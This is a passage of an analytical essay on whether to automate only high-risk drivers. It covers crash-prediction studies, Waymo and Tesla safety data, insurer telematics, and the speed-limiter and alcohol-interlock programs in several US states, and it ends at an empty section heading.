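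The base rate, meaning how common risky people are, also affects how many flags are false positives. In the earlier example of a hundred drivers, ten have 0.20 crashes a year and ninety have 0.03. Flagging everyone who crashed in the past three years catches, on average, 4.5 of the risky ten and 7.7 of the safe ninety. A safe driver has a 9% chance of being flagged, but safe drivers are so numerous that they make up most of the flagged group. If the machine has 0.04 crashes a year and costs nothing, replacing the flagged drivers leaves about 4.06 crashes a year, while replacing everyone leaves 4.0. Selective automation would be better than replacing everyone if the sorting were perfect, but three years of crash records don't sort these drivers well enough.

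If the planner uses a stricter rule and flags only drivers with at least two crashes, 78% of the flagged drivers are risky, but the rule misses nearly nine of the ten risky drivers.

*Strategies for Estimating Driver Accident Risk* (Gebers, 1999) tested 17 formulas on the records of about 140,000 California drivers. The best one combined age, sex and license class with earlier citations and crashes. It flagged 27.6% of the drivers who crashed in the next four years and 15% of those who didn't. California's existing penalty-point system flagged 25.3% of the drivers who crashed, and picking the same number of people at random would have flagged about 17%.

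About 72% of the drivers flagged by the best formula had no crash in those four years. Some of them may still have been high-risk, because a driver with a true rate of 0.20 crashes per year has a 45% chance of having no crash in four years. The number of false positives is unknown because nobody can observe drivers' true crash rates.

The 1,000 drivers ranked riskiest by the best formula had 603 crashes in four years, or 0.15 crashes per driver per year. The top 20,000, one driver in seven, averaged about 0.09. In the hypothetical group of 100 drivers, the riskiest tenth averaged 0.20. Real records separate drivers much less sharply than this example does, which narrows the range of costs in which selective automation is better than automating everyone or no one.

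Predictions for individuals are also uncertain. In an example from *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026), which uses synthetic data, a driver has a predicted rate of 0.22 claims a year, but the upper bound at 80% confidence is 0.39.

### Why flagged drivers improve anyway

The California drivers with two crashes in 1993–95 averaged 0.667 crashes a year in that period and 0.099 a year over the next three years, a drop of 85%. If they had all taken a safety course at the start of 1996, an evaluator could have credited the course with that drop even if it had no effect.

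This is regression to the mean. People selected for an extreme result tend to have a less extreme one next time, because luck contributed to the first. Drivers with no crashes in the first period likewise went from zero to 0.047 crashes a year, and that increase is not evidence that a clean record made them careless.

Some of the two-crash drivers may have become more careful, and California sent warning letters to drivers with enough penalty points and suspended the worst. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate those effects from luck. Measuring a program's effect requires a comparison group of drivers with equally bad records who weren't in it, ideally chosen at random. If the comparison group fell to 0.099 crashes a year and the program's drivers fell to 0.080, the program prevented 0.019 crashes a year per driver, rather than the 0.587 that a before-and-after comparison would suggest.

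The same caution applies to devices that courts order after a conviction, because the offense may have come during an unusually bad period in the driver's life, and their driving might have improved without the device.

### How concentrated crashes are

Drivers with repeated crashes are much riskier than average, but they are rare. In California, drivers with at least two crashes in the first period made up 1.6% of the sample and had 3% of the crashes in the second. Drivers with no crashes in the first period had 80% of those later crashes. Replacing every driver who had crashed in the first period with a perfect machine would therefore have removed only a fifth of later crash involvements.

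Citations are more common than crashes, so they can be used to flag more drivers. About 12.5% of drivers had at least two citations in 1993–95, and they had 20% of the crashes in the next three years. The 67% with no citations had 56% of those crashes. Over six years, half the drivers had at least one citation, and that half had 62% of later crashes, but a rule that flags half of all drivers is hardly selective.

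These figures include everyone involved in a reported crash, regardless of fault, and many of the crashes only damaged property. Less research covers the most severe crashes. *A systematic review of statistical models and outcomes* looked for studies that used drivers' histories to predict fatal and serious-injury crashes, and 20 studies qualified out of 1,105 records.

### Which evidence predicts best

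Gebers found that citations predicted later crashes slightly better than earlier crashes did, with correlations of 0.096 and 0.074 over three-year periods, where 1 would be perfect. Using both was better than using either alone. The correlations are low partly because crashes depend on chance. If the second gamma curve is right, even knowing every driver's exact underlying crash rate would give a correlation of only about 0.27. Results vary a lot between studies. *Predicting Crashes Using Traffic Offences* mentions correlations from −0.2 to 0.5.

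Some specific offenses by truck drivers seem to be strong warning signs of future crashes. The American Transportation Research Institute studied 583,805 truck drivers in 2022 (Overdrive, *The violations convictions most closely linked to future crashes*). A violation for failing to yield raised the likelihood of a future crash by 141%, and an earlier crash raised it by 113% (CDLLife, *Study finds that truckers who did these 4 things increased the likelihood*).

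Serious convictions are harder to interpret. California drivers with one major citation, such as for drunk or reckless driving, had only 1.1 times as many later crashes as drivers with none. Drivers with two citations of any kind had 1.8 times as many crashes as drivers with a clean record. Gebers suggests that jail and license suspensions reduce the risk from serious offenders, and suspended drivers who stay off the road can't crash.

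*Citation & Culpability Technical Report* (Mooney, Coomes and colleagues, 2024) avoided that problem by comparing the at-fault driver with the not-at-fault driver in each of 281,748 crashes in Washington State, who were on the same road at the same time. The at-fault drivers had 2.2 times the other drivers' odds of having received a criminal driving citation in the previous three years. The ratio was 2.9 for the previous six months and 2.0 for the previous five years. This comparison is more relevant to a program like Virginia's, in which offenders can keep driving with a speed limiter instead of serving a suspension.

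How well a suspension identifies risky drivers also depends on the offense. In Washington, 38% of the criminal charges were for driving after a suspension had ended but before the driver had completed the paperwork to get the license back. Mooney and colleagues left these charges out of their main analysis because they saw them as a sign of trouble with bureaucracy, not bad driving. California DMV (2020) reports that some people who lost their licenses for non-driving offenses had crash risks close to those of ordinary licensed drivers. A trigger based on any suspension would therefore flag many people who are not high-risk drivers.

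Camera tickets are a newer kind of evidence. A planned Michigan bill would use them, along with ordinary speeding tickets, to decide who must have a speed limiter, according to Daily Press' *Tougher speeding law is in development* (2026). Cameras catch speeders regardless of where police patrol, but a photograph of a license plate identifies the car, not the driver. The studies above don't show how well camera tickets predict crashes, because Gebers did not report them separately and the Washington records exclude most speeding tickets.

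Age predicts crashes even for people who have no record yet. In California, drivers aged 16 to 19 had 8.5 crashes a year per 100 drivers, compared with 5.2 for all ages and 3.8 for those aged 65 to 69. The difference is larger for fatal crashes per mile, which are nearly three times as common among drivers aged 16 to 19 as among those aged 20 and over, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, quoted in the Daily Press. Citations also predict crashes more strongly for older drivers. In one of Gebers's models, each earlier citation raised the odds of a crash by about 66% for drivers aged 70 and over, 20% for those aged 22 to 69, and 12% for those aged 18 to 21.

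Insurers list credit scores among their rating factors, but those lists don't show how much the scores improve predictions once an insurer knows a driver's age and claims. A planner would need to know that before using credit to decide who keeps control of a car. Credit scores also don't measure anything a person does behind the wheel.

Recorded driving, which insurers call telematics, is the most direct evidence. A device in the car logs data such as mileage, time of day and hard braking. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026) cites studies in which such data improved claims prediction, though the improvement isn't necessarily large. The main advantage is that the data can reveal risk sooner, because a driver may brake hard many times before crashing once. But someone still has to work out which of those events matter, and *Assessing Driving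 Risk Through Unsupervised Detection of Anomalies* (2024) points out that the rarity of crashes makes this difficult. It adds that many methods assume a person's driving stays the same over time, which is doubtful if people drive differently when they know a device is recording them.

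## What do insurance and crash records show?

Choosing between selective and uniform automation also requires an estimate of *a*, the harm expected if the machine takes over. For cars, most of the evidence comes from one driverless taxi company, Waymo, and compares its cars with the average human driver. As in the example of a hundred drivers, a machine can be safer than the average driver and still be worse than most of the people it would replace. It has to be safer than careful drivers to reduce their crashes too.

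### Average drivers and careful drivers

The average crash rate includes drunk and distracted driving, so a car that only matches it crashes less often than a drunk driver but more often than a sober one. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) makes this point and estimates the crash rate of a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious.

Police records can't provide that estimate, because they don't show how many miles people drive while distracted without crashing. Goodall used a study that recorded more than 3,500 drivers in their own cars over about 30 million miles. Analysts coded the driver's behavior in 905 crashes and in 19,732 short samples of ordinary driving. Model driving made up about 18.7% of the ordinary driving but only 12.3% of the crashes, which implies a crash rate about two thirds of the average.

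| Kind of driving | Crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| All driving | 2,020 |
| Sober | 2,010 |
| Rested | 2,007 |
| Cautious | 1,479 |
| Attentive | 1,350 |
| Sober, rested, cautious and attentive | 1,347 |
| With a child in the rear seat | 673 |

These rates are nearly ten times those in police data because the recordings include low-speed bumps that did no damage. Including these bumps also helps explain why sobriety makes so little difference here, since drunk driving accounts for few miles and few minor crashes but plays a much larger part in fatal ones. Distraction is far more common. Drivers were distracted in 52% of the ordinary samples and 68% of the crashes, and attention alone accounts for nearly all of the model driver's advantage.

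The model driver describes a way of driving, and the same person may drive this way in the morning and read text messages at the wheel in the evening. Defining careful drivers by their records doesn't work well either. Goodall notes that many people never crash, so a machine that had to match the safest 1% of drivers might never be allowed a single crash. Some drivers with the cleanest records may also hardly drive. The model driver is still a useful stand-in for the people a selective policy would leave in control, though even they don't always drive that carefully.

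### Driverless cars

The best independent test of Waymo comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 to compare driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human-driven miles, according to the IIHS summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

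Crashes involving automated cars and human drivers were hard to count in the same way. For most of that period, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. A crash counted if an airbag deployed, but probably not if someone complained of pain but left the scene. Of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% met this standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with nobody driving.

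Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, so they don't seem to be avoiding crashes by braking in ways that make other people hit them.

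A driver with two thirds of the average crash rate would have about 2.7 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 53% below that, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since its 64 crashes in 50 million miles are consistent with a true rate of roughly 1.0 to 1.6 per million. Waymo's rate is 68% below the average, and the closest human match in Goodall's estimates is a driver with a child in the back seat, who crashes 67% less than average. The better machine in the earlier example of a hundred drivers was also 68% below average, and in that example only the cost of automation could justify not replacing the safe drivers.

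The difference is even larger in insurance claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims, in which someone else seeks compensation for damage or injury, over 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) lists nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. These were 88% and 92% below the rates for human drivers in the same areas, and 86% and 90% below the rates for people driving the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking. Two injury claims is a small sample, but human drivers would have had about 25. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true rate would normally produce seven, the reduction would be about 70%.

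Liability claims are a better guide than crash counts to the harm a driver does to others, because they leave out most crashes that were someone else's fault. The human benchmark is less exact because it uses people who live in the area and combines all types of road, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) cites a US death rate per mile 2.7 times higher on surface streets than on freeways, so the difference in roads probably makes Waymo look worse than it should.

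Waymo also publishes its own comparison, which covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. The table compares these results with those of the average driver and of a careful driver who crashes a third less often.

| Waymo's record | Compared with the average driver | Compared with a careful driver |
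|---|---|---|
| Crashes in all four cities (IIHS) | 68% lower | 53% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 64% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 57% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 3% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 56% higher |
| Property-damage claims (Swiss Re) | 88% lower | 82% lower |
| Bodily-injury claims (Swiss Re) | 92% lower | 88% lower |
| Injury crashes through June 2026 (Waymo) | 82% lower | 73% lower |

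The right-hand column applies the same one-third reduction to every measure, which is a rough assumption. Careful drivers probably have a bigger advantage in severe crashes, where alcohol and speed matter more. But to match Waymo on injury crashes, they would have to be 82% safer than average, far more than the 33% assumed here.

San Francisco and Austin are the exceptions. Waymo began limited operation in Austin only in 2024, so the 4% figure is based on few miles. Waymo reports that it had driven 21 million miles there by June 2026, enough for a much firmer estimate. In San Francisco, Waymo was only about as safe as a careful driver, possibly because its cars drove on streets where crashes are more common. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe an analysis of a driverless service in San Francisco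 that moved into denser areas after its commercial launch. Human drivers on the same streets would have crashed over 30% more often than the county average. If that applied to all of Waymo's miles in the study, the 35% reduction would become about 50%. Scanlon and Kusano work for Waymo, but their point is reasonable and would apply to any taxi fleet that spends its day downtown.

Deaths are too rare to compare yet. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 270 million miles of ordinary driving would produce about three deaths. We also can't safely infer the death rate from minor crashes. In the police data that Scanlon and colleagues analyzed, fatal crashes more often involved a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or vehicles traveling in opposite directions.

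All of this evidence is about Waymo. Regulators require driverless companies to report crashes but not miles, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies of crash rates are therefore limited to companies that publish their mileage. The IIHS researchers counted 50 reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a rival, but couldn't calculate a crash rate for it. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo's cars may well be safer than those whose crash rates we can't calculate. A planner who wanted to replace human drivers would need figures for the particular system they planned to use.

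### Partial automation

Most automation that people can buy for their own cars is partial. The car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Partial automation has a much weaker safety record than Waymo's cars. In 2024 the insurers' institute reported that research on Nissan and BMW cars had found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes.

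Tesla's own figures seemed to favor Autopilot, its partial automation system. From mid-2018 to early 2021, Tesla's cars had 43% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than when drivers used only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, adjusted this comparison for road type, because drivers did 93% of their Autopilot miles on freeways but only 30% of their other miles. In the recordings of ordinary drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as common per mile off the freeway as on it.

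Those three numbers account for most of the gap. If Autopilot had no effect and the freeway crash rate were 1, the Autopilot miles would have an average rate of 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01, or 1.07, and the other miles would have a rate of 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01, or 1.71. Autopilot would appear to reduce crashes by 37% only because people use it on safer roads. After the full adjustment, Goodall found that the 43% advantage shrank to 10%, and in two of the eleven quarters Autopilot had the higher crash rate.

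Even the remaining 10% may not be an effect of Autopilot. Drivers often switch it off to change lanes or leave the freeway, which are riskier moments, although Tesla counts crashes within five seconds of switching off as Autopilot crashes. Some features also don't work in rain or snow. The adjustment is approximate, because the figures on road use come from a study of 28 vehicles, many of them driven around Boston. Tesla's data are also old, and its software has changed a great deal since 2021. The calculation is still a good reason to be wary of newer claims that compare automated miles with human miles on different roads.

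Partial automation might fail to improve safety even if the software drives well, because it changes what the driver does. IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) describes research in which drivers found it harder to stay alert as systems became more reliable, even when they knew about the problem and resolved to concentrate. In one fatal crash, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a highway divider while its driver was playing a game on a phone. Attention is also the most important factor in the model-driver estimates, so a system that reduces it can easily cancel out its own benefits.

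### What insurers learn by watching drivers

Many insurers offer a discount to drivers who let a device or phone app record how they drive. People who join these programs have fewer claims. This may be because safer drivers are more willing to join, which is called a selection effect, or because being watched makes people drive more safely. The distinction also matters for automation, because people who choose to buy automated cars may already differ from other drivers.

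Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a voluntary program at a large US insurer in which drivers agreed to be tracked for a short period in exchange for a possible discount on later premiums. The data covered more than a million customers from 2012 to 2016, according to the NBER summary *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021). The study found that both causes were real.

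The method depends on the monitoring being temporary. To measure the effect of being watched, the researchers compared the same people during and after monitoring, so differences between people who joined and people who didn't can't explain the result. These drivers made 30% fewer claims while monitored than afterward. A comparison group that never joined helps to rule out other causes of the change. To measure selection, one can compare people who joined with people who didn't when neither group is being monitored. The joiners were still less risky after their monitoring stopped, so they had been safer drivers to begin with. Their scores also strongly predicted their later claims, which means the insurer learned something from the recordings that it couldn't learn from age, address and past claims.

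A 30% reduction is close to the gap between an average driver and a model driver, and it came without automation. Monitoring is therefore a serious alternative to replacing people, at least where it can continue. But the 30% applies to volunteers, who were safer than average, so the program doesn't show how a reckless driver would respond to compulsory tracking. Even if such a driver also improved by 30%, a rate of 0.20 crashes a year would fall only to 0.14, still far above a good machine's rate.

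Jin and Vasserman also estimated that the average customer would give up $93 to avoid being monitored, perhaps because of privacy or the effort of driving more carefully. They estimated the program's total gain at about $13 per driver per year, after subtracting rival insurers' lost profits. About two thirds of that came from safer driving, and the rest from prices that matched people's risk more closely. Because the average gain is much smaller than $93, making the program compulsory could leave many people worse off. The gain could be larger for the riskiest drivers, but they were the least likely to join.

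### Giving automation to the safest drivers first

Tesla once did the opposite of selective automation, giving self-driving software first to the drivers it scored as safest. In the fall of 2021 it began releasing a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software, which could handle city streets, to ordinary customers. Customers who wanted it had to let the car score their driving from 0 to 100, based on behavior such as hard braking, sharp turns and following too closely. Tesla started with drivers who had a perfect score, then lowered the required score in stages, and in late 2022 it opened the software to anyone in North America who had paid for it.

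There is a sensible case for this order. Despite its name, the software needed a driver to supervise it and catch its mistakes, so its crash rate depended on the driver. Suppose a careful driver has 0.03 crashes a year without the software and a careless driver has 0.20. Suppose also that the software makes two dangerous mistakes a year, and that the careful driver catches 99% of them and the careless driver 90%. The software would then lower the careful driver's rate to 0.02 crashes a year and leave the careless driver's at 0.20.

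Now suppose better software makes only one dangerous mistake every five years. The careful driver's rate falls to 0.002 crashes a year and the careless driver's to 0.02. Automation now prevents 0.18 crashes a year for the careless driver, more than six times as many as for the careful one. Giving automation to the safest drivers first therefore makes sense only while they often have to correct the software's mistakes. As the software improves, the riskiest drivers should get it first.

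IIHS recommends something similar based on the driver's state. If a driver ignores repeated warnings to pay attention, the car should slow to a stop and then lock that driver out of the partial automation for the rest of the trip. The lockout takes automation away from a driver who has just failed to watch the road, which is reasonable only if that driver is more attentive without the system.

A score based on braking and cornering is also an imperfect test of how well someone will supervise, because it measures driving, and supervising requires staying alert when there is nothing to do. People may drive differently while trying to earn access. A company that starts with its safest customers will also get crash statistics that make its software look more effective than it is. If the first users normally have 0.03 crashes a year and the average driver has 0.047, their cars will crash 36% less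 often than average even if the software makes no difference.

### What insurers charge for automated miles

A few insurers have begun to treat automated miles as safer. In January 2026 the US insurer Lemonade announced a policy for Tesla owners that would cut the price per mile by about half when the car's self-driving software was on. Others in the industry are more cautious. The journalist Noah Washington reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (2026) that NAMIC, a trade association of US insurers, wants reliable data on how often automated cars crash, how severe and costly the crashes are, and what causes them before insurers price automated miles differently.

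Insurance premiums depend partly on repair costs, so they don't directly measure safety. Driverless cars carry expensive sensors that even a light impact can damage. If a car has half as many crashes but each one costs twice as much to repair, the insurer's repair bill stays the same, although fewer people get hurt.

Insurers also have trouble predicting how a driverless car will perform in a new place. Jang's credibility analysis of Waymo gave each city's own record a weight of only 12% to 46%, even though the data included 648 crashes over about 116 million miles. More than 90% of the miles came from three metropolitan areas, and a new city may have different junctions, weather and pedestrians. Software updates may also change Waymo's driving from year to year more than a person's driving usually changes, which makes older miles less useful as evidence.

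A percentage discount on insurance could, in principle, lead only risky drivers to automate, without any government order. In a made-up example, an insurer halves the premium for anyone who lets the car do all the driving. A safe driver who pays $1,000 a year would save $500, and a risky driver who pays $4,000 would save $2,000. If the software costs $1,200 a year, only the risky driver would save money by buying it. The discount targets risky drivers only as well as the insurer can identify them. If the software needs supervision, those drivers may also be the least likely to catch its mistakes.

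Discounts for monitored driving give the most dangerous drivers little reason to join, because they reward people who already drive well. Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* reports discounts of up to 30% or 40% for drivers the insurer considers safe, and none for those it considers high-risk.

Overconfidence may also keep risky drivers from choosing automation. Goodall describes a survey of 504 people in which 81% rated themselves safer than the median driver, and two thirds wanted self-driving cars allowed on the road only if the cars were safer than their own driving. Someone who crashes often but feels safer than most will underestimate how much automation would reduce their risk, so a discount has to make up for that misjudgment as well as the price.

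Early buyers of automated cars were not the riskiest drivers. In a 2018 survey of 424 Tesla owners that Goodall used, people aged 55 to 74 made up 47.5% of owners, compared with 27% of licensed US drivers. Only 0.7% were aged 16 to 24, an age group that makes up 12% of licensed drivers and crashes about twice as often per mile as drivers overall.

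## What happens when only offenders' cars are restricted?

Speed limiters and alcohol interlocks are the nearest thing to a real trial of selective automation, because governments have imposed them on only some drivers. They are simple devices, not AI, and they leave nearly all of the driving to the person. Interlocks have been in use long enough for researchers to count the deaths they may have prevented, but courts have only just begun to order speed limiters.

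### Virginia's program, step by step

A driver can enter Virginia's program through a court or through the licensing agency. The Code of Virginia's *Suspension of license on conviction of certain reckless offenses; restricted licenses* lets a judge order the device instead of a suspension after a conviction for reckless speeding. Reckless speeding means driving at least 20 mph over the limit, or faster than 85 mph on any road (Boleman, 2026, *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*). If the driver exceeded 100 mph, the judge must order the device unless the court suspends the license. The order lasts from 60 days to six months for speeding, and from six months to two years for street racing.

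When a driver has too many demerit points, the Virginia DMV issues a 90-day suspension. The driver has 30 days to either accept it or enroll to use the device for nine months.

VASAP, the state agency that runs Virginia's interlock program, also runs its speed assistance program. According to VASAP's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP) Client Portal*, a driver has 15 days to enroll after a court order, and must then fit a device to every car they own or regularly drive, including a borrowed one. A technician inspects each device at least every 60 days. The device also keeps an electronic log, which courts can use as evidence.

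The limiter stops the car from accelerating past the posted limit, but it cannot brake, so a driver who moves from a 55 mph road to a 35 mph road has to slow the car down. It also doesn't enforce the changing limits in school and construction zones, where people on foot are often close to traffic. Each time the car is started, the driver can exceed the limit by 5 mph for 30 seconds, up to twice, for merging and emergencies, as Hurd (2026) reports in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'*.

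Some drivers have had trouble with the maps. If the satellite position drifts, the device may place a car on the wrong road. In Hurd's example, the device assigns a car on a 65 mph highway to a 35 mph street beside it, so the driver can't accelerate even though the surrounding traffic is moving 30 mph faster than the cap. Drivers complain less when the limit is too high, because that error only lets them speed. Company fleets have had similar errors near highway entrance ramps. IIHS's *New report provides road map for fleets to roll out anti-speeding tech* states that suppliers can generally correct them within as little as 24 hours, though that is too late for a driver already on the ramp.

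By mid-October 2026, courts and the DMV had made 145 referrals and 90 devices were in use (Harmon, 2026, *Virginia reckless driving program installs 90 devices in first 3 months*). Hurd put the number of drivers at about 100 in early November. One of them had already got into trouble for tampering with the device, which is a crime.

### Compared with what?

The usual alternative to the device is a suspended license, so comparing these drivers with people who drive freely would be misleading. Suspensions would prevent all of their crashes if everyone obeyed them, but about 75% of drivers with suspended licenses keep driving, according to AAMVA's *Model Intelligent Speed Assistance Act* (2026), a template law from the association of North American licensing agencies.

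Suppose those 75% drive as much, and as badly, as they did before. A suspension then prevents 25% of crashes while it lasts, and a limiter ordered for the same period has to prevent more than 25% to do better. For drivers with too many demerit points, the limiter lasts nine months and the suspension only three. Over the nine months, the suspension prevents about 8% of crashes, so the limiter only has to prevent more than that. Both thresholds should probably be higher, since people driving illegally have good reason to drive less and to avoid attention.

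A judge can also combine a suspension with a restricted license that allows only certain trips, such as commuting. Hurd reports that offenders who can choose between a commute-only license and the limiter tend to choose the limiter. These drivers mind a cap on their speed less than a limit on where they can go. Their choice is some evidence of how they value control, which is part of *c*.

Their choice also makes the program hard to evaluate. The law allows a court to consider a device that the defendant had installed before trial, and one defense attorney told Boleman that he would encourage many of his speeding clients to install one. People who follow that advice may be more cautious, or more afraid of losing a job, than offenders who do nothing. If they later crash less, a selection effect could explain it. Regression to the mean would also make almost any group of recent offenders look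 better the next year.

With only 100 drivers, even a perfect comparison group would probably not show whether the device reduces crashes. The California drivers with two crashes in three years later had about 0.1 crashes a year each. If Virginia's offenders are similar, 100 of them would have about five crashes in six months without the device. A limiter that prevented 30% of those crashes would reduce the total to three or four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction, researchers would need roughly 3,000 drivers with the device for six months each and 3,000 comparable drivers without it. At the pace of its first three months, Virginia would take about eight years to enroll 3,000.

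A larger program could provide a fair test, because the rules change at 100 mph. A driver convicted at 101 mph must get either the device or a suspension, while one convicted at 99 mph may get neither. Drivers just above and just below 100 mph should otherwise be much alike, unless lawyers negotiate the recorded speed down. The test would still measure the program's overall effect, not the effect of the speed cap alone. An insurer's customers made 30% fewer claims while a device recorded their driving, and Virginia's limiter also records driving, so some of any benefit might come from the recording rather than the cap.

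### Other places, other triggers

Washington State's program is due to start in January 2029. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1596* (2025), drivers lose their license for 60 days after moving violations on three occasions in a year or four in two years. If at least one of those violations was for "excessive speeding," they must then use the limiter for 120 days. Speeding is excessive at 10 mph over a limit of 40 mph or less, or 20 mph over a higher limit. Drivers convicted of reckless driving must use the limiter for 150 days after their suspension ends, according to the Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *WTSC legislative update for Commission April 17 2025* (2025). Courts must also require at least six months with the limiter for anyone who sped excessively while committing a criminal traffic offense.

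Illinois's law covers more extreme speeders, those who have lost their license after two convictions for going at least 26 mph over the limit. The governor signed it on June 26, 2026, according to a press release from the advocacy group Families for Safe Streets, *Governor JB Pritzker Signs Landmark "Stop Super Speeders" Bill into Law* (2026). The program starts on January 1, 2028, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Illinois Intelligent Speed Assistance Law* (2026). Someone who has already been through the program twice must keep the device for at least three years, according to a bill summary on the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

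New York City is setting up its own version, but the rest of the state is not taking part. According to the Daily Press, the idea caught on there because the city's speed cameras had already identified many repeat violators. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 16 camera tickets in a year.

| Place | What triggers the device | How long it lasts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
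| Virginia | Reckless speeding, racing or too many demerit points | 60 days to 2 years | Running since July 2026 |
| Washington State | Reckless driving, or several violations including one for excessive speeding | 120 or 150 days, or at least 6 months by court order | Starts January 2029 |
| Illinois | Two convictions for 26 mph or more over the limit | At least 3 years for a third enrollment | Starts January 2028 |
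| New York City | Repeated speed-camera tickets | Not yet in force | In preparation |

Washington's trigger is closest to what predicted crashes in California, where two citations of any kind were a stronger warning sign than a single major one. But a limiter prevents only crashes that depend on speed. A Washington driver could qualify with one speeding ticket and two for running red lights, and the limiter wouldn't stop that driver from running more red lights. The Illinois trigger probably misses more of the drivers who will crash, but it selects people whose main problem the device can address.

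The exceptions differ as much as the triggers. Washington allows three overrides a month, while a Virginia driver who makes four trips a day could use about 240. Washington also allows overrides only for passing a slower vehicle, and only at the speed and for the distance needed to do so safely. But it exempts most employers' vehicles during working hours, so a delivery driver could have a limiter on the family car and none on the van. Virginia requires a device in work vehicles and doesn't let participants drive commercial vehicles.

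Carscoops' *Caught Doing 100 MPH In Virginia?* reports that Washington, D.C., began using the devices before Virginia but, as of July 2026, had released no data on whether they work. Maryland's law provides for a pilot from October 2026 to 2031. Hurd also lists Georgia as starting a program, but Boleman reports that its governor vetoed the bill.

### What happened in city vehicles

Most of the available US results for active speed limiters come from fleets, and the best known are from New York City's. The city fitted limiters to 50 of its vehicles in August 2022. Over the first four months and 133,400 miles, the vehicles stayed within the limit 99% of the time and hard braking fell by 36%, according to the trade magazine Government Fleet. AAMVA's template law cites the *NYC Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (2024), by the Volpe Center, a US transportation research center, for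 a 64% reduction in speeding.

Less speeding is good evidence that the limiter works as designed, but weaker evidence about crashes. The fall in hard braking is more informative, since the limiter doesn't control the brakes and drivers who brake hard less often may be getting into fewer dangerous situations. But hard braking is only a proxy, and data from fifty vehicles over four months can't show much about injuries.

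The city later expanded the program to 500 vehicles, including 158 chosen because their drivers regularly sped. This is selective automation within a fleet, though the city selected vehicles rather than individual drivers. It often set the limiters to 11 mph above the posted limit to help drivers get used to them, Government Fleet reports. At that setting, a limiter has no effect on someone who drives 5 mph too fast. In the South Australian figures, most of the benefit of slowing everyone slightly came from mild speeders, so a generous margin meant to win drivers' acceptance could lose much of a limiter's benefit.

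A city can also discipline its employees and take away their vehicles, so a convicted street racer in a private car may respond quite differently. The city has since obtained nearly $30 million in federal money to help add 1,700 vehicles, according to Government Fleet's *Slowing Down, Ramping Up*. The expansion should eventually allow a count of crashes.

### Alcohol interlocks

Interlocks provide much better evidence, because US states adopted them at different times and for different groups. Some states required them only for repeat offenders or drivers with very high alcohol levels, while others required them after every drunk-driving conviction. Both policies are selective, but the second covers far more drivers.

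*Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths in the United States* (Kaufman and Wiebe, 2016) compared 18 states that began requiring interlocks for all convicted drunk drivers between 2004 and 2013 with the 32 states that did not. The study adjusted for lasting differences between states and for national changes from year to year. Three years after the laws took effect, alcohol-related crash deaths were 4.7 per 100,000 people a year in the states with all-offender laws and 5.5 in the others, a difference of 15%. The true difference could have been as small as 2% or as large as 27%.

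*Ignition Interlock Laws* (McGinty, Tung and colleagues, 2017) covered a longer period, 1982 to 2013, and found a smaller effect. Laws that applied to all offenders were associated with 7% fewer fatal crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit. Laws that applied only to high-risk groups, such as repeat offenders, may also have reduced fatal crashes, but only after two years.

The smaller estimate is easier to believe. Fewer than one in ten drunk drivers in fatal US crashes have a recent drunk-driving conviction, so interlocks on convicted drivers' cars could not have prevented 15% of the deaths just by blocking those drivers. The rest of the reduction would have to come from people who stayed sober because they feared getting an interlock, or from other measures those states took against drunk driving. Neither study could assign the laws at random, and a state that tightens one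 drunk-driving law probably tightens others.

Still, both studies suggest that a policy for all offenders saves more lives than one for only the worst offenders. One reason is that a false positive does little harm. A first offender who would never have driven drunk again has to blow into a tube before each trip, which is annoying and a little humiliating, but can then drive anywhere at any legal speed. Because the device interferes so little with sober driving, its trigger can be less precise than that of a limiter that sometimes holds its driver to 35 mph on a highway.

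### When the device comes off

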